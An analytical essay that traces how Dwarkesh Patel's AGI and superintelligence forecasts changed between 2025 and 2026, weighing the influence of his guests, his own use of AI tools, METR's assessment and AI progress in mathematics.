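Millidge's forecast is harder to track. In the remark that Patel quoted in December 2025, about the effort companies were putting into expert training data, Millidge said only that his timelines had become slightly longer. In the September debate, he expected about three years until AI could do the whole job of a white-collar remote worker, including a complex month-long project with other people. He agreed that it would take about five years, until roughly 2031, for AI to surpass the best experts at all cognitive work.

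He still had a version of his December worry. According to 张, he thought that real jobs contain many odd little tasks, and that AI would master some fields late simply because nobody had given it the computing power to learn them. But he also thought AI was close to overtaking people.

Patel compared this to chess, where computers' ratings climbed steadily for decades but their results against the best people changed abruptly. Under the standard Elo rating formula, a player who is *d* points behind an opponent can expect to score

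1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A chess program rated 400 Elo points below the human champion would score about 9 percent against the champion. If it then gained 800 points at a steady pace, it would score about 91 percent. Millidge accepted the comparison with AI progress and thought AI would have to level off very soon to avoid a similar change. But office work, unlike chess, requires many skills, and AI may acquire them at different times.

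The other two guests in that debate disagreed most about research. Schulman expected AI to make researchers ten times as productive within two years and to surpass the best experts in three or four. O'Neill thought both would take five to ten years, because he doubted that he could absorb results and choose the next experiment that much faster. They were closer on AI remote workers, which both thought could arrive in limited form within about a year.

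Douglas's forecast seems to have hardly changed. In May 2025 he and Trenton Bricken told Patel that AI could automate white-collar work within five years (by spring 2030). In autumn 2026, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast with Douglas and a colleague, reported that they thought AGI might come within a few years. Douglas said that he had still been writing code line by line eighteen months earlier, and that a model could now work alone for a day or two, like a junior member of his team.

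This is compatible with what he told Patel, and he watches the newest models closely. But "a few years" could mean 2028 or 2031, so it doesn't show whether his expected date changed. His May 2025 prediction about expense receipts is easier to check because he set a deadline of the end of 2026.

In the April 2025 episode, Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu recalled that Dario Amodei had predicted AGI in two or three years when he came on the show in 2023, and Besiroglu joked that Amodei had one more year. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he was 90 percent confident that there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045. Andrej Karpathy had estimated a decade that October, which means 2035.

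### Christiano's one chance in three

Christiano's forecast changed the most. When he first came on the show, in October 2023, Patel asked when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Christiano gave a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down.

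His original 15 percent would be about 2.5 percent a year if spread evenly over the years until 2030. His new estimate for a single year is about 13 times as high, and more than twice the entire original 15 percent.

The two milestones are different, but both require AI far beyond human ability. In 2026 Christiano described systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling them. The new number is also somewhat higher than an unconditional forecast would be, because he assumed that nobody slows down. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the change.

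Christiano's main reason was that AI companies were automating their own research, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of that work. He said he had been thinking about the danger especially in the past few weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Christiano's account of what would happen was much like one Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Mowshowitz also thought that even people who had expected fast progress, himself included, had underestimated it.

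The METR assessment influenced several of these forecasts. Kokotajlo's group called it their most important evidence, Patel used it in his essay three days later, and Mowshowitz described Christiano's new predictions as another prominent reaction to it. Three well-informed people arrived at similar dates in the same month, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached those dates independently. Mowshowitz complained that many of the forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

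### Did Patel persuade any of them?

Patel's argument about continual learning was prominent. In his November replies, he called himself one of the main people who had been making it for a year and a half. After he published it, several forecasters moved their AGI dates later.

That timing is weak evidence, because many forecasters changed their estimates in 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison of prominent forecasts, found that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and others moved to later dates that year. Of the people it followed, only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The company says it had to stretch some people's definitions of AGI to compare them, but so many changes in the same direction suggest that the forecasters were responding to the same news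 about AI.

The guests' reasons support this. Greenblatt cited GPT-5 when his timelines lengthened and new programming agents when they shortened. Kokotajlo agreed with much of Patel's essay in June 2025, but his median was already later than when he began writing *AI 2027*. The slow pace he and Lifland later measured would have been a good reason to move it later still, whatever he thought of Patel's argument. Millidge's doubts about expert training data came before Patel's December essay, which quoted them.

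O'Neill's reasoning for a long forecast is the closest to Patel's. He expected superintelligence to take five to ten years, partly because so many jobs require continual learning and the use of very long histories. He also had his own evidence, since he trains models for a living. 张 reports him saying that models begin to forget earlier abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it avoids much of this damage but also adds little new knowledge.

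Kokotajlo gave continual learning much less weight. In November 2026 he told Patel that AI's need for so much data and similar limitations would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had taken over AI research. He had made much the same argument in his reply to the June 2025 essay, when Patel still thought people would have to solve the problem first.

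## Did experience, guests or events change his mind?

Patel had heard Kokotajlo's argument well over a year before he accepted it, so hearing it can't have been enough to change his mind. His reasons for a forecast may also differ from what caused him to adopt it, since he could have changed his mind for one reason and found a much better one afterward.

Patel's main argument in 2025 probably came from his experience with the podcast tools, as he said. Guests supplied several of his other arguments, and he already leaned toward doubt. In 2026, progress in mathematics seems to have persuaded him to accept an argument that some of his guests had been making all along. His own experience had little to do with that change.

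| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Patel complains that models aren't useful enough, and says Epoch researchers have changed his mind about an intelligence explosion |
| April 17, 2025 | Interview with Erdil and Besiroglu |
| April 21, 2025 | Patel complains in print that he can't give models lasting feedback |
| May 2025 | Interview with Douglas and Bricken |
| June 2, 2025 | Patel writes that his timelines have lengthened |
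| Autumn 2025 | Interviews with Sutton, Karpathy (October 17) and Sutskever (November 25) |
| December 2, 2025 | Patel expects AGI in "the next decade or two" |
| May 28, 2026 | TRIGGERnometry reports that he expects the decisive change in five to ten years |
| June 30, 2026 | Interview with Sanderson |
| September 2026 | OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes solution; debate with Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill (September 11); interview with Brown (September 17) |
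| November 5, 2026 | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic |
| November 13, 2026 | Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 |
| November 16, 2026 | Interview with Christiano |

These are publication dates. Patel recorded the interviews earlier, so the order is only approximate where the dates are close together.

### What he took from Erdil and Besiroglu

Patel opened the April interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), by arguing for short timelines. He said the models seemed almost there. Teaching them to reason had apparently taken only about 1 percent more computing power, so he asked why teaching them to act as agents should be different. He cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI could do was doubling every seven months, which might mean month-long or even year-long tasks by 2030. He also said that he was easily distracted and only slightly better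 than the models at keeping a long plan in his head.

A month later he argued the other side against Douglas and Bricken. Interviewers often argue against their guests, so neither conversation is a good guide to what he believed. The June essay is a better one, and parts of it closely resemble what Erdil and Besiroglu had told him.

In April Besiroglu had answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. He said someone trying to build it in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of text, and then a way to make the model fast enough to practice. By June, less than seven weeks later, Patel had switched sides on this question. He made a similar point about how long reasoning models had taken, and used it to argue that computer use would be slow too.

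Erdil had also argued that people mistake one visible task for a whole job. Patel made much the same point in June when he claimed that models could do many of an office's subtasks without replacing its employees. He quoted Erdil and Besiroglu's company, Mechanize, on the shortage of data on computer use, and in July he told the Limitless Podcast that he loved how they had put it.

Patel disclosed in the notes to the April episode that he is an angel investor in Mechanize. The investment suggests that he thought highly of its founders. It gives him no obvious reason to prefer a later date for AGI, since the company aims to automate all work.

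### Who raised continual learning?

Patel's central argument, that AI can't learn on the job, doesn't seem to have come from them. Besiroglu listed abilities that AI might still need, but learning on the job wasn't among them. Patel made the argument in print four days after the episode came out, and in May he raised it with Douglas and Bricken, who resisted it.

In the May interview, Patel introduced this point with an example from mathematics. He said that someone stuck on a proof can ask herself why and learn from the answer, but that he saw no such step in the training methods that companies like DeepSeek had published. Bricken, recalling his undergraduate courses, said that students can struggle for a long time until a teaching assistant shows them where they went wrong. Patel then turned to jobs, where a boss explains the mistake in general terms, and finally to his own attempts to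 get work out of the models.

Bricken thought Patel was underestimating how much instruction people need. Someone who had never used Photoshop would probably look for a demonstration before trying to edit a photo. He also suspected that the models were too small. He compared a model of 2 trillion parameters with the human brain, which he said has 30 to 300 trillion connections, or 15 to 150 times as many. Larger models learn more from each example, so some of the problem might go away as models grew.

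Patel didn't address either point in June. Douglas and Bricken had given him a forecast to argue against and practice in defending his complaint, but he clearly didn't get the complaint from them.

There is also some independent evidence that he was using the models as he described, though it doesn't show that the results were good. The April episode carried an advertisement for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that described it as the model the podcast used most, for generating transcripts, finding clips and building new tools. Transcripts and clips were two of the three jobs he scored at 5 out of 10 in June.

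His experience reinforced doubts he already had. He had raised the problem of inefficient learning in 2023, and his estimated probability of AGI by 2040 had fallen before he wrote about the tools. He said the April essay had started as "an attempt to consolidate some thoughts from the last few interviews", so his guests had some influence on the first published version of his complaint.

The hundred hours added a specific diagnosis, that models lose what they have learned when a session ends. He was unlikely to get that diagnosis from a benchmark, or from Erdil and Besiroglu's count of missing abilities. Without the tools, he would probably still have written a cautious essay in 2025, but it might have been about scarce data and slow engineering.

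The change was modest, whatever its cause. In July, Patel told the Limitless Podcast about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in the 1990s had used the growth of computing power to predict AGI in 2028. Patel called that prediction "not that far off the money".

### The skeptics he interviewed that autumn

Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever came on the show after the June essay, so their interviews couldn't have prompted it. The interviews may have made him more confident in its argument and influenced what he wrote next.

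On the show, Karpathy complained that reinforcement learning extracts very little feedback from a long attempt. Patel published his essay on the same problem a month later. But Toby Ord had also written about it that October, so Patel may have taken the idea from either or both of them.

The timing of Patel's December essay suggests that Sutskever also had some influence on him. Patel published it a week after Sutskever's episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose subtitle quotes Sutskever's remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The essay mentions Sutskever, and poor generalization is one of its main themes. But Patel had already raised the problem with Douglas in May, and his best December example, the biologist's slides, came from a dinner.

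Patel also chose these guests. Having just written a popular essay about what models lack, he would naturally want to talk to distinguished people who also thought models lacked something, and each conversation probably made him more confident. That could help explain why he kept his view through the winter.

In October 2025 Patel wrote an essay about the construction of AI data centers with Romeo Dean, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Six weeks later Patel still rejected their argument about automated research, so working with Dean had not changed his mind about it.

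### Why experience doesn't explain 2026

By the spring of 2026 Patel was getting much more out of AI. He told TRIGGERnometry that he would have to hire several analysts to do the same work, which could cost him seven figures a year. According to a September advertisement accompanying the Brown interview, Grok Bot, which made animations for the show's advertising, had "learned all of our specs and preferences". This is paid copy, but it describes the ability whose absence had led Patel to lengthen his timelines.

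If Patel's own use of AI had been driving his forecast, he should have shortened it sharply then, not in November, when he still couldn't use GPT-6 as his video editor.

Patel gave TRIGGERnometry a different reason for doubt, that the models were "not amazing at discovery" and didn't ask good questions. Mathematics directly tested whether they could make discoveries. In the November essay, Patel recalls asking Dario Amodei two years earlier why models that knew so much about so many fields didn't connect ideas and make discoveries. AI had since produced hundreds of important results in mathematics, often by making such connections. Patel had asked the question before he knew about these results, which makes it easier to believe that they changed his mind.

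But AI had already made a discovery of this kind by the June interview with Sanderson, and he had responded by proposing harder tests. The Dwarkesh Podcast's description of that episode presented mathematics as a concrete preview of AI progress in other fields. However, one of Patel's chapter headings was "Why real-world tasks don't fit into RL environments".

In June he apparently thought that AI's progress in mathematics was a preview of its progress elsewhere, but that much of the world was too unlike mathematics for AI to advance as quickly there. By November he had decided that AI research was similar enough to mathematics. The Navier–Stokes solution made the progress far more impressive, but he also needed an argument for that similarity.

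METR's assessment probably came too late to have started the change. It appeared only eight days before the essay, and Patel said his views had been shifting for three months. His opening question in the September 11 debate already suggested a shorter timeline. But METR's numbers are the first and best evidence he cites, so they are still an important reason for his new view. They may have made him more confident or affected the date he chose.

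### Whose argument did he adopt?

In their replies to Patel's June 2025 essay, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had both given him the main argument, that companies could automate AI research before models learned on the job as people do. Greenblatt then came on the show in the summer of 2026, around the start of the three months in which Patel changed his mind. At the start of the November essay, Patel credits debates "both on and off the podcast" but doesn't say which mattered most.

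The September debate gave him some of the rest. According to 张, O'Neill distinguished research with a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example was the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, Alec Radford of OpenAI decided to have a model predict the next word in a huge amount of text. O'Neill saw this as a flash of human intuition rather than a product of optimization, and said nobody knew whether AI could make such a leap.

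Patel's November argument relies on a very similar distinction, but he thought that solving well-defined problems would take AI research most of the way. If O'Neill is right that the next big step requires another leap like Radford's, that assumption is the part of Patel's argument most likely to be wrong.

The three guests also expected companies to go from releasing new models every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour. They thought continual learning would be solved at that point. They had given Patel an explanation of how his bottleneck could disappear gradually, without anyone inventing a method that learns as a person does.

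Six days later he released the interview with Noam Brown. They spent about eighteen minutes of it on what progress in mathematics implies for automated AI research, and the comparison between the two fields became the main one in his essay. Douglas, who had argued against him in 2025, supplied the example of the transformer.

Christiano is a less likely source than Patel's later remarks suggest. When Patel introduced Erdil and Kokotajlo's conversation, he said that he and Christiano had both explained why superintelligence could come soon. But the Christiano interview came out three days after the essay and has a chapter on METR's findings, so they probably recorded it around the time the essay was published. Christiano could still have influenced Patel in private.

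Patel also had help from Thomas Larsen, who already believed in early superintelligence. Larsen belongs to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027* with him. In the November essay, Patel thanks Larsen, Gabe Fried and Max Farrens, the podcast's general manager, for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing. Larsen probably affected which evidence and arguments went into the essay. It is harder to say whether he helped change Patel's mind, because people often choose collaborators after deciding what to argue.

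The best evidence that events helped change Patel's mind is that he rejected this argument in December 2025 and accepted it eleven months later. The argument had hardly changed in that time, but AI had been shown to do more. In December he doubted that a system without a child's basic learning abilities could solve a problem that researchers had failed to solve for generations. By the following autumn, such a system had solved one in mathematics.

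Others saw the same results and weren't persuaded. Lambert wrote his October essay after a week in San Francisco. He had often heard top researchers predict that AI would soon be better than them at their jobs, but he still didn't expect rapid progress to lead to general superintelligence.

### His friends and his audience

An obvious alternative explanation is that Patel's friends changed his mind. In 2024, the host of Fundrise's podcast introduced him as part of the very small community that might be inventing AGI, and mentioned his close friendships with rising people inside AI companies. The friendships also come up in his own interviews. In April 2025 he said he had been discussing METR's results privately with Erdil and Besiroglu. In May Douglas mentioned a conversation from a recent dinner. Patel introduced the September debaters as friends from whom he learned a lot every time they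 talked.

These friendships don't explain the June 2025 essay very well, because he wrote it partly to disagree with two of his friends. In May 2026 he was still describing himself as the skeptic among Silicon Valley types. The friendships better explain his change in November 2026, when he moved closer to his friends' views. But many other people were also shortening their forecasts then, and they were all responding to much of the same news, as Mowshowitz noted. Because he hears so much about AI from the people building it, his friends' influence is hard to separate from that of events.

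Patel also makes his living from an audience, and audiences tend to reward striking claims. His April 2025 essay, "Questions about the Future of AI", contained an early version of his complaint about feedback and had 354 likes on a Dwarkesh Podcast list of top posts. His June essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", had 1,454, about four times as many, though it had been up for six weeks less. No other item on the list had reached 1,000.

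The likes came after he had written the essay, so they can't have caused the view in it. But he had been publishing for years and presumably had some idea of which titles attract readers. This may help explain why he announced a fairly small change in his odds so boldly, and then complained in July that people were reading too much into the title. Success could also have made the view harder to give up, since he became one of the people best known for it. He did give up an important part of it seventeen months later, although "superintelligence by 2030" was about as striking a claim.
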